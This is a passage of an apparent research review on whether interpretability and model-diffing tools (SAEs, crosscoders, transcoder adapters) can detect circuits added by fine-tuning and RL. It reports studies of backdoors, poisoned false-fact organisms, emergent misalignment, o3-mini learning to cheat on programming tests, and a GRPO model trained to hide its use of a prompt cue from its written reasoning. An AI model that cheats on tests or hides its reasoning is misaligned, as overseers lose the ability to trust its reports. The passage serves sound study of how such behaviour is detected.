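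The likely reason is that text itself has structure. Most words are rare, and a random network still produces a similar pattern each time for the same word, so an SAE can find a feature for "Tuesday" in an untrained model. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as features for abstract concepts should, while features in random models still responded to only one token or a few.

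Earlier research had found clearer differences. Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that these scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. SAEs trained on chess-playing transformers extracted much more from trained models than from random ones. The criticism applies mainly to average scores in large language models. In a model trained with RL, a feature labelled "wait" is weak evidence of a checking mechanism, because a random network could also have a feature for that word. A feature that responds to wrong totals in many different wordings, but not to correct ones, would be stronger evidence.

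### Does reading activations help to predict behaviour?

All these tests check whether a tool has found the right parts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead tested whether tools help someone predict what a model will do. *Would This Change Your Answer?* describes CHIVE, their method for finding odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and testing its causes by editing the prompt.

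In one conversation, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained the function randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as investigator, guessed that the names "max" and "min" had caused the mistake, and renamed them "a" and "b". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers before the change and in 1 of 30 after it.

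The researchers turned such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They used only clear cases, in which the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points (true claims) or at most 15 (false claims). Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools up to five times: an SAE, a natural-language autoencoder that describes an activation in words, or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

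The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each number is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
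| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The researchers also found no improvement when they studied Qwen3-8B, allowed more tool calls, or ran an automated overnight search for better instructions.

The tools did affect the predictions, changing between 8% and 16% of Opus's answers. Most of these changes were towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. In one case, Gemma filled in a missing Twitch channel name with "xqc", copied from the settings of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly answered that changing the setting would make no difference.

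Tool outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation, but lacked the causal link between them. The autoencoder's output included that link for only three of 479 true claims.

CHIVE doesn't measure fidelity in the sense used here. Its explanations are about which part of a prompt matters, and a tool could describe Gemma's internal steps perfectly without helping anyone predict the effect of a particular edit. CHIVE also excludes patching and steering, because a predictor that could intervene on the model would come close to running the experiment. It doesn't test transcoders or attribution graphs, and it suggests that finding causes may require access to weights or circuits. The conversation alone was also strong evidence, since many of the behaviours were simple mistakes with visible causes.

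The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have a secret and asked an investigator to uncover it. Karvonen and colleagues think those tests were easier because the secret shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so no concept in the activations stands out.

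Supporters of these tools often reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses to test in other ways. The researchers checked four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour, and the published cause was among the models' first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few to show that tools never suggest anything surprising, but they show that a tool's suggestion should be compared with what a reader would guess without it.

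Anthropic uses similar tools in the safety reports that accompany its models. Karvonen and colleagues write in a post on the company's Alignment Science Blog that the tools are still valuable there despite this result, because the behaviours in those reports are often more sophisticated and nothing else gives evidence about the model's internal states. But they say that causal claims based on the tools' outputs should count only as suggestive until someone tests them by intervening. The same applies to an SAE feature for "wrong total" that is active just before a model writes "Wait". Its activity suggests that the model represents the error, but researchers would have to change the feature to find out whether it makes the model stop to check.

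## Do comparison tools report new features that are not there?

An imperfect tool could still compare two models well if its errors were the same on both. Separately trained SAEs may not meet this condition, since even two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model can learn largely different features. Model-diffing tools, which compare the internals of two related models, are therefore often trained on both models at once. Joint training removes this source of false differences but introduces others.

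### One feature, two vectors

Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It is a sparse dictionary like an SAE, but it reads the activations of both models on the same text. For each feature, its encoder computes a single strength f, which applies to both models. Its decoder has two vectors per feature, b for the base model and t for the fine-tuned one, and reconstructs each model separately:

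base activation ≈ sum over features of f × b

tuned activation ≈ sum over features of f × t

If the base model has no use for a feature, b should shrink to zero during training. Researchers therefore judge whether a feature is new by comparing the lengths of its two vectors:

relative norm = ½ × [1 + (length of t − length of b) ÷ length of the longer vector]

A score of 1 means that only the tuned model has the feature, and 0 means that only the base model has it. A feature whose two vectors are equally long scores 0.5 and counts as shared. The usual cutoff for "new" is 0.9, which allows the base model's vector to be up to a fifth as long as the tuned model's.

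The cutoff matters less if the scores form separate peaks near 0, 0.5 and 1, as they often do when researchers compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found no clear peaks when comparing two models with different architectures, and used cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.7, a feature counts as specific to one model even if its vector in the other model is 60% as long.

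### How the penalty creates false novelty

A zero vector is weaker evidence than it seems. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identify two ways in which a crosscoder can label a feature as new when the base model already has it. Both come from the L1 penalty that the original crosscoder uses to keep its descriptions sparse:

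penalty = sum over features of f × (length of b + length of t)

They call the first problem latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same vector of length 1, and that it is active with strength 1. The crosscoder can describe it with one shared feature, at a cost of

1 × (1 + 1) = 2

It can also use a feature found only in the base model and another found only in the tuned model, at a cost of

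1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2

The two descriptions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the true one. The false one can even use fewer features. For example, both models might use the concept on some texts, only the base model on others, and only the tuned model on a third group. An accurate description needs three features, one for each group, but two features, one per model, can cover all the texts at the same penalty.

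The other problem, complete shrinkage, affects features that are weak in the base model. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the tuned model's activation and 0.25 to the base model's, with f fixed at 1, and the loss squares the reconstruction error and multiplies the penalty by 0.6. Keeping b at its true length adds a penalty of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 to the loss, while setting it to zero adds only 0.25² = 0.0625 in error. Training therefore removes b, but only shortens t to 0.7. The true lengths would give a relative norm of 0.875, which is below the cutoff, but the trained lengths give 1, so a feature that RL only strengthened could look new.

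### How many new features survived?

Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling to find such errors. It multiplies the tuned model's vector for a supposedly new feature by the feature's activation on each token, then finds the single scaling factor that makes these products best fit the base model's activations. It does the same for the tuned model's activations and divides the first factor by the second. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. For example, if the feature is active on 100 tokens and the concept is present at full strength on all of them in the tuned model but on only 70 in the base model, the ratio is 0.7.

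The test can also show which error occurred. If complete shrinkage occurred, the missing feature should appear in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. If latent decoupling occurred, other features should have reconstructed it.

To address this, they replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, about 100 per token in their main experiment. The loss no longer penalizes the length of b, so it no longer favors removing a weak but useful vector. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a shared concept into two features, because the split uses two of the limited places instead of one.

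The table shows how many features each type of crosscoder labelled as new, and how many remained after removing those with a ratio above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: labelled new | L1: remaining | BatchTopK: labelled new | BatchTopK: remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 1,044 | 134 | 133 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,232 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 773 | 17 | 15 |
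| Gemma-2-2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after RL | 59 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The L1 crosscoder's error rate was highest for the only pair of models that differed by RL, where 58 of the 59 features it reported as new were false positives. A researcher who trusted the vector lengths would have wrongly reported that RL created dozens of features. Crosscoders with a sparsity penalty are still in use, for example in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026).

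The number of features that pass also depends on how strict the test is. In the Gemma comparison, requiring a ratio below 0.4 would leave 201 of the L1 crosscoder's features, and requiring a ratio below 0.2 would leave 13. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 features that met the strictest requirement, more than the 134 it labelled as new, so the remedy did not work simply by reporting fewer features.

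BatchTopK found no new features in the RL pair, but this doesn't prove that RL only reused old ones. The comparison covered one middle layer of a small model, and BatchTopK tends to favour shared features. When Latent Scaling was used instead of vector lengths, two features had ratios below 0.4 and 22 had ratios below 0.6. The starting model had also learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the comparison can't show what RL would have added to a base model.

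### What a surviving feature means

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the Gemma features affected behaviour. They added groups of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the real chat model's predictions. With BatchTopK, the half of the top-ranked features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of an answer, while the other half closed 6%. With L1, features with higher relative norms did not have a larger effect. Some of the BatchTopK features were easy to interpret, such as one for questions containing false information. Strengthening another, for harmful requests, made the chat model initially refuse to explain how to make cheese.

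These features help to produce chat behaviour, but the concepts they represent may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that is now active in different situations. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of features that pointed in almost the same direction, even though one was labelled base-only and the other chat-only. Some of these pairs were active on overlapping texts, as latent decoupling predicts. Others were almost never strongly active together, which suggests that both models represent the concept in the same way but use it in different contexts.

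The mismatch detector from the arithmetic example could easily produce such a result. Suppose it was active only on pupils' homework before RL and only on the model's own solutions afterwards. A crosscoder could then correctly report a feature that is active on those solutions in the RL model but not in the original model, yet it would be wrong to call the detector new, because it already existed before RL.

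A feature's direction can also rotate during fine-tuning, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, warns that dictionary methods can't reliably distinguish this from a new feature. Latent Scaling doesn't solve this problem. If a concept's direction turned by 60 degrees and the crosscoder split it into two features, the new direction would fit the base model's activations with a ratio of cos 60° = 0.5. The feature would pass the 0.6 test even though the base model already had the concept. The review recommends treating supposedly exclusive features as hypotheses.

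### Looking only at the difference

Crosscoders use most of their capacity to represent what the two models have in common. Researchers can instead subtract one model's activations from the other's and train an SAE on the result. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) reports that this worked better than an L1 crosscoder at finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The explanation is that a backdoor might account for 10% of the difference between two models but only 1% of their combined activations. The study did not test a BatchTopK crosscoder.

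Another option is the dedicated-feature crosscoder described in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which reserves some features for each model. These features are exclusive by design, so their exclusivity is not evidence that the models differ. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) applied this method to a model trained with RL to use software tools. The reserved features captured the strongest differences but did not fully isolate the new ability. Passing the pre-RL base model's activations through the crosscoder also raised that model's rate of correct tool use by 6.8 percentage points, so some of what the crosscoder learned from one model had carried over to the other.

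Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) combine subtraction and reserved features in *Delta-Crosscoder*. They set aside 80% of a BatchTopK crosscoder's features for differences between the models and add a second loss:

delta loss = ‖(tuned activation − base activation) − sum over reserved features of f × (t − b)‖²

The remaining features help reconstruct each model but can't contribute to the predicted difference. Some of the training text is answers that one of the two models wrote to general prompts, which makes differences between the models easier to detect.

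The researchers tested this on ten model organisms, which are models trained to have a known property. Six had learned to give harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Two had been trained on documents asserting false facts, such as that professional bakers recommend 450°F for cakes. One played a guessing game with the secret word "gold", and one had come to prefer cats after training on sequences of numbers. For each organism, they took the three reserved features with the highest relative norms and steered the model by adding or subtracting their vectors. In all ten cases, they judged that at least one feature accounted for the trained behaviour. With ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, they found such a feature in at most five cases.

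Kassem and colleagues describe this as a method-level false-positive rate of 0%. But they count a false positive when a method finds no feature that controls the behaviour, which most people would call a miss. A false positive usually means a reported feature that matches no real difference. They acknowledge one top-three feature that had no measurable effect on its model's misalignment, but they also say that in most organisms only the highest-ranked feature caused the behaviour. The other features could be real changes that don't affect the behaviour, or artefacts, and steering can't distinguish between the two.

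Their better evidence about false positives comes from comparing two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B. This measures the noise floor, the difference a tool reports when nothing relevant has changed. They scored each feature by one vector's share of the two vectors' combined length, so 0.5 again means the feature is shared. Every reserved feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so its longer vector was at most about 3% longer than the other. None of these features controlled any behaviour.

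This test shows that the method doesn't report large differences between identical models, but it is easy to pass because two copies have exactly the same activations on the same text. After RL, many activations will differ slightly for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. A harder test would compare two models trained in the same way on different random samples of the same data. The number of features the tool labelled as specific to one model would give a more realistic noise floor.

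The steering results also suggest that a feature specific to the tuned model may not be new. When the researchers steered the original model with the cake feature, it too began to endorse baking at 450°F, and steering with the main feature for harmful advice made original models misaligned. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the harmful-advice feature corresponds to an ability that was already present but normally inactive. The result shows that the original models' later layers could respond to this feature's direction, but not whether anything in those models ever produced it. Either way, some of the processing that leads from the feature to the behaviour existed before tuning.

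### Why narrow training is easy to detect

Success on these organisms may also be weak evidence about RL, because their training leaves unusually clear traces. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 organisms of the same four types. They took the first five tokens of each of 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between the original and tuned models' activations at each position. Adding this average difference to the tuned model's activations made it write text that resembled its training data, even in response to unrelated requests. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model trained to love cats mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

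GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models with information from these differences and five questions, but for only 39% without that information, even with 50 questions.

The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" whatever the text. To test this, they changed the tuned model's activation to match the original model's along the average difference. All three models tested then predicted the fine-tuning data worse, and two predicted ordinary text better. In the third, the result for ordinary text was no clearer than for comparison directions.

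Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces, and one unrelated example for every ten on the subject was enough to weaken them a lot. With equal amounts of each, the GPT-5 agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. One of the three models also learned the false facts less well, so its weaker trace may partly reflect weaker learning. Broad chat training left minimal or no detectable traces.

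A method that finds the cake feature has therefore found a difference that is present on almost every token. RL on a mixture of mathematics, code and logic has no single subject that a model could represent all the time. RL on mathematics alone might leave a partial trace, since the researchers found such traces after training on moderately narrow subjects, but they did not test RL. Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes show that it can find a strong, concentrated change, but they are much weaker evidence that it could find a mismatch detector that matters on only a few tokens in a long solution.

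### Modelling the change in computation

Crosscoders, like SAEs, describe activations and not the computations behind them. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) address this in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They keep the base model's MLP layers fixed and train a small transcoder beside each one to supply what fine-tuning changed:

base MLP output + adapter output ≈ tuned MLP output

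The researchers compared a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers. They used the tuned model's attention weights and adapters with 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, about 229,000 in all. To check that the adapters explained something the attention weights did not, they also tested a hybrid with the tuned model's attention and the base model's MLPs.

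| Model | Tokens on which its top prediction differed from the tuned model's |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid without adapters | 28.5% |
| Hybrid with the sparsest adapters | 13.6% |
| Hybrid with the densest adapters | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its MLPs fully retrained | 8.5% |

The adapters also reproduced the tuned model's long answers and typically recovered 50% to 90% of its accuracy gains. To test more than outputs, Hu and colleagues replaced only some of the tuned model's layers with adapter layers. The predictions were always closer to the tuned model's than when adapters replaced every layer. This suggests that later layers were not merely compensating for large errors in earlier ones. However, the adapters could still reach similar results by different steps, as ordinary transcoders can.

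A language model classified a sample of 7,000 adapter features by the text that activated them. Only 8.6% seemed specific to reasoning, while 37% concerned technical subjects and about 48% looked like features found in any language model. Hu and colleagues call these counts a rough measure, and the counts don't show which features matter most.

The researchers closely studied hesitation, one of the model's reasoning habits. In one example, the model had correctly worked out that the answer to a competition problem was 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". The researchers traced this prediction to two groups of adapter features. One group raised the probability of words such as "wait" and "hmm", and the other was active on formatting tokens in the prompt. They saw no meaningful contribution from the "70" and no adapter features that checked the answer or represented uncertainty.

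They then tested the explanation by removing all 5,623 features in the two groups, 2.4% of the total. The frequency of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens, and the average answer shrank from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four tests but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. When they added the features to the hybrid, which almost never wrote "wait", the frequency rose to 8.2. Changing either group alone had a much smaller effect, and changing 50,000 random features also did less.

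This resembles the case in the arithmetic example where a model learns to write "Wait" without acquiring a mismatch detector, but the evidence is limited. The features affect how often the model writes "wait", but that doesn't show why it does so at a particular moment. The graphs also represent only adapter features as separate steps, so a detector that already existed in the base model would not have its own step.

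By design, every adapter feature represents a change in MLP computation, so the method doesn't have to sort features into shared and new. But Hu and colleagues note that a new computation can respond to an old representation. The hesitation features drew mainly on information from the base model's own layers. Hu and colleagues take this as support for earlier findings that reasoning training repurposes existing representations for backtracking. This would be recombination if training created the link from those representations to "Wait", or reuse if training strengthened a link the base model already had.

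The adapters do not explain changes in attention. These changes alone did not produce long reasoning in the hybrid, but they might in a model trained with RL. The tuned model learned through supervised fine-tuning to copy another model's written reasoning, including its hesitations. Rewarding a model only for correct answers would more strongly favor hesitating when something was wrong.

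## Would the tools notice a new circuit if there were one?

Comparison tools can report new features that don't exist, as the L1 crosscoder did for two Qwen models that differed only by RL. They can also miss real ones. Misses are harder to study because they leave researchers no feature to test. Every new circuit a tool misses also makes RL look more like reuse. Much of the evidence for reuse in large models comes from methods that would have had trouble detecting new circuits.

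### Do old features survive post-training?

Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which an SAE trained on a base model still worked on the post-trained version, and they take this as evidence that post-training mostly keeps the model's existing concepts. One of their citations supports a narrower claim. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers trained the SAE on a post-training snapshot, not on the base model. Its reconstruction error and feature sparsity stayed stable when they applied it to other snapshots. But if RL had already built a feature in the snapshot used for training, the SAE could have learned it along with the features from pre-training, and it would have seemed to come from pre-training too.

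The researchers used this SAE to compare an early post-training snapshot with the finished model. They averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens in a set of prompts, then ranked the features by how much the average had risen. On prompts designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most. Suppressing features like these could make the model more willing to cooperate with misuse. The researchers think the model may already have been able to recognise artificial tests near the start of post-training, and that this recognition then became more prominent. If so, post-training reused an existing ability. Post-training included RL from human and AI feedback, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of other methods.

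Ranking features by their average increase makes rare ones easy to miss. A feature that rises by 10 on one token in 1,000 has the same average increase as one that rises by 0.01 on every token. On ordinary chat prompts, the features that rose most were mostly related to the chat format, such as the colon after "Human". The mismatch detector from the arithmetic example might be active only once in a long solution, so it could rank far below them. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed, but warned that this was not conclusive.

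### The toxic persona

The best-known case of reuse concerns emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied it with an SAE trained on the GPT-4o base model. The SAE had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active on any token. They trained it on pre-training text because they expected the crucial representations to form during pre-training.

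They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the finished GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice or insecure code, and compared its feature activations on 44 prompts before and after this training. They took the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest of these, which they call the toxic persona, was most active in web text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its vector made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

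The toxic persona feature's activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. It rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the behavioural test had found any misalignment. Steering the original model towards the toxic persona lowered its loss on the bad-advice data, which suggests that training would favour the feature because activating it alone helps the model predict the bad answers.

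Later studies strengthen the case. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on misaligned data amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation in four open-weight models. Steering aligned models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers searched a million documents from a pre-training corpus for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

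A direction found by examining a misaligned model may only describe the result of training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a set of directions before any misaligned model exists, then compares their effects with those of random sets of the same size. This is better evidence that training used something already present in the model.

However, the internal evidence from Wang and colleagues comes from supervised fine-tuning. They also trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with RL, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona. They point out that a reward contains much less information than a written example, so general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. But they examined only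 the behaviour and written reasoning of these RL-trained models. When another o3-mini model learned through RL to cheat on programming tests, they measured its behaviour but used the SAE only on a GPT-4o model that had learned from written examples of cheating.

Even for supervised fine-tuning, "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" acknowledges that it doesn't know how training activates the toxic persona feature. Training could have strengthened an old connection to the feature or made a new one. The finding is therefore good evidence that training reused a feature, but it doesn't show whether training reused an existing circuit or recombined existing parts into a new one.

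Monitoring the toxic persona feature also doesn't catch every kind of change. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on some human-written datasets, including harmless ones, led to answers that the grader marked as misaligned, although many were barely coherent. The feature was not very active in these models, so an auditor who monitored only this feature would have seen little sign of the change. Wang and colleagues think the cause is probably different from that of emergent misalignment.

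### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for old structure without an SAE. They had three post-trained models answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers that fit it. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the differences between roles.

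In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as evaluator and consultant, with the model's default character near the consultant end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis with a simple subtraction:

Assistant Axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average activation across the other roles

To find out whether this structure came from pre-training, Lu and colleagues gave answers written by the post-trained Gemma 2 27B to its base model and repeated the analysis. The main directions were nearly identical. The researchers also used the axis from two post-trained models to steer their base versions. When the base models continued the phrase "My job is to", steering towards the Assistant made them describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a spiritual purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes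 from helpful human characters in pre-training, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

The steering result shows that the base models could already use this direction. The matching directions are weaker evidence, because both versions of Gemma processed the same answers. A ghost's answers and a consultant's answers use different words, and any good text predictor would represent that difference. The two versions could therefore represent the characters the same way even if post-training had built a new mechanism for choosing between them.

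Researchers who look for the largest directions are also less likely to find a small new one. On ordinary chat answers, the role directions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest is probably about the answers' content and syntax, but it could also include mechanisms unrelated to character.

The table shows how little of this evidence isolates RL.

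| Study | Models compared | Training that separates them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning | SFT | Features from an SAE trained on the base model |
| Wang and colleagues | o3-mini before and after further training | RL | Behaviour and written reasoning |
| Lu and colleagues | Base models and their post-trained versions | All of post-training | Directions in activations |
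| Anthropic | Early and final snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The later part of post-training | Features from an SAE trained during post-training |

### Searching under the streetlight

Marks and colleagues rely on most of this evidence, but they caution that representations a model reuses from pre-training may be easier to interpret than ones it learns from scratch in post-training. If so, the features researchers can currently study come disproportionately from pre-training. They call this bias toward what is easier to study a streetlight effect.

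The bias could be large. Suppose RL changes 100 features, 50 old and 50 new, and researchers can interpret 80% of the old ones but only 20% of the new ones. They will find 40 old features and 10 new ones, and report that 80% of the change is reuse. Examining more models the same way would repeat the error and make researchers more confident in it.

There are plausible reasons for such a gap. Wang and colleagues labelled their features using public web pages and chat logs. A feature that RL created to keep track of a long proof might hardly respond to such text, or might respond to something superficial in it. It might also represent an intermediate result with no everyday name. Anthropic found minimal change in features on documents like those used in pre-training, but a feature that RL created for solving problems would be least likely to be active on such documents.

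The researchers don't claim to have measured the gap, and it may be small. Minder and colleagues found some chat-specific features with their improved crosscoder that were easy to interpret, but those features are subject to the same selection. They show that some new-looking features are interpretable, but not how many uninterpretable ones the researchers passed over.

### What an old dictionary does with a new feature

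A tool trained only on the earlier model has a more basic limitation. Its features are fixed, so it has no feature for a direction that appears later. Suppose RL adds a new feature with strength s and direction n to an activation:

activation after RL = activation before RL + s × n

The SAE has to describe the extra part with its old features. Whatever it can't describe goes into the reconstruction error. For example, suppose the SAE has one feature along the first of three perpendicular directions, labelled "mistake", and another along the second, labelled "hesitation". It has none along the third. RL creates a mismatch detector with strength 10 and direction (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), which adds

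10 × (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) = (4.8, 3.6, 8)

The SAE could represent this as an increase of 4.8 in "mistake" and 3.6 in "hesitation", with an error of 8. In this example, a new feature caused both increases, but a researcher would see two old features become more active just before the model writes "Wait", and could reasonably conclude that RL had strengthened them. If the new feature's direction had been (0.8, 0.6, 0), the SAE would have reconstructed it from the old features with no error.

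In real SAEs, features overlap, and each usually has to pass a threshold or be among the strongest on a token to count as active. If a new feature overlaps only weakly with many old ones, the old ones may all stay inactive, and all of the new feature ends up in the reconstruction error.

Researchers could look for new features in the SAE's error, but a new feature may barely change the average error. Suppose a typical activation has a squared length of 10,000 and the SAE normally leaves 20% of it, or 2,000, unexplained. The mismatch detector's leftover length of 8 adds 8² = 64 to the squared error if it is perpendicular to the rest of the error, an increase of about 3% on tokens where the detector is active. If the detector is active on one token in 100, the average error rises by about 0.03%. Even 100 new features like this one would raise the average by about 3%, which a researcher could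 easily call stable.

The number of active features may be no more informative, because the TopK SAE that Wang and colleagues used activates 64 on every token by design. Good transfer of an SAE is good evidence that training did not replace most of the model's representations, but training could still have made many small additions.

Wang and colleagues compared models before and after brief, narrow fine-tuning, and expected the representations to stay similar enough for a standard SAE to work. They say that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders. A crosscoder is trained on both models, so it can learn a direction that only the later model uses, although BatchTopK crosscoders tend to favour shared features and can miss some of these directions.

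Recombination poses a different problem because it may not add any new directions. If RL connects an existing mismatch detector to an existing restart component, an SAE trained on the base model can reconstruct both features perfectly. A better dictionary would not reveal the new connection, because the change is in how one feature affects the other.

### A model organism trained with GRPO

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar tried to use reconstruction error to detect new computation. They used GRPO to train a small model, Gemma 3 1B IT, to rely on a cue in the prompt without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The model's accuracy was 98% with the cue and 38% without it. They then applied cross-layer transcoders trained on the original model to the GRPO version, reasoning that GRPO had added new computation wherever the transcoders failed to reconstruct the new activations.

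The approach found a difference, with failures concentrated in layers 20 to 23 and two transcoder features active on every tested prompt in the GRPO model but on none in the original. But the change specific to the cue was only about a tenth of the total change GRPO caused, and Singhal and Kumar concede that the transcoders could not distinguish cue processing from harmless changes in format.

This makes the other findings hard to interpret. The two features belong to a dictionary trained on the original model, so they probably correspond to something that model represented on other text. They might be old features active in a new situation, or they might be absorbing part of a new direction, as "mistake" and "hesitation" did in the example above. Since they were active on every prompt, they could also reflect a change in format.

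A transcoder may reconstruct an old feature poorly if RL makes that feature much stronger than it ever was in the transcoder's training data. Reconstruction failures could therefore result from reuse, recombination or a new mechanism.

Singhal and Kumar also compared prompts whose cue pointed to the right answer with prompts whose cue pointed to a wrong one. The pattern of reconstruction failures was almost the same, with a correlation of 0.971. They say this proves that the model learned a general way to conceal its use of the cue, whatever the cue's content. But a large change in format common to both kinds of prompt would also produce a high correlation. Suppose the shared change varies ten times as much as the part specific to each kind of prompt, and the specific parts are unrelated. The correlation would be

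10² ÷ (10² + 1²) ≈ 0.99

The observed value is therefore close to what we would expect even if the tool had detected almost nothing about the concealment.

Using more prompts would not by itself solve the problem. Averaging removes random variation, but GRPO changed the format consistently, so that change would remain in the average. This was a favourable case in some respects, because the researchers knew what behaviour they had trained and could vary the cue. An auditor looking for an unknown circuit in a model trained on many tasks would have neither advantage.

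The organism is still one of the few in which researchers used RL to install a known behaviour and then tested whether a tool could isolate it. But the organism doesn't show that the behaviour required a new circuit. The original model was already post-trained and could presumably detect the cue, so GRPO may only have changed how strongly the cue affected the answer and whether the model mentioned it.

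### How much is a null result worth?

How much we learn when a tool finds no new circuit depends on the tool's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. Sensitivity is the probability that the tool reports a new circuit when there is one, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports one when there is none.

If 100 of 200 RL-trained models have a new circuit, a tool with 30% sensitivity misses 70 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it also finds nothing in 90 of the 100 models without one. So of the 160 models where the tool finds nothing, 70, or about 44%, have a new circuit. A null result therefore lowers the probability of a new circuit only slightly from the initial 50%. With 95% sensitivity and the same false-alarm rate, the tool would miss only 5 new circuits, and the probability after a null result would be 5 ÷ 95, or about 5%.

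For any starting probability p, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, the calculation is

probability after a null result = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table uses a false-alarm rate of 10% throughout.

| Probability of a new circuit before the test | After a null result, 30% sensitivity | After a null result, 60% sensitivity | After a null result, 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
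| 20% | 16% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 31% | 5% |
| 80% | 76% | 64% | 18% |

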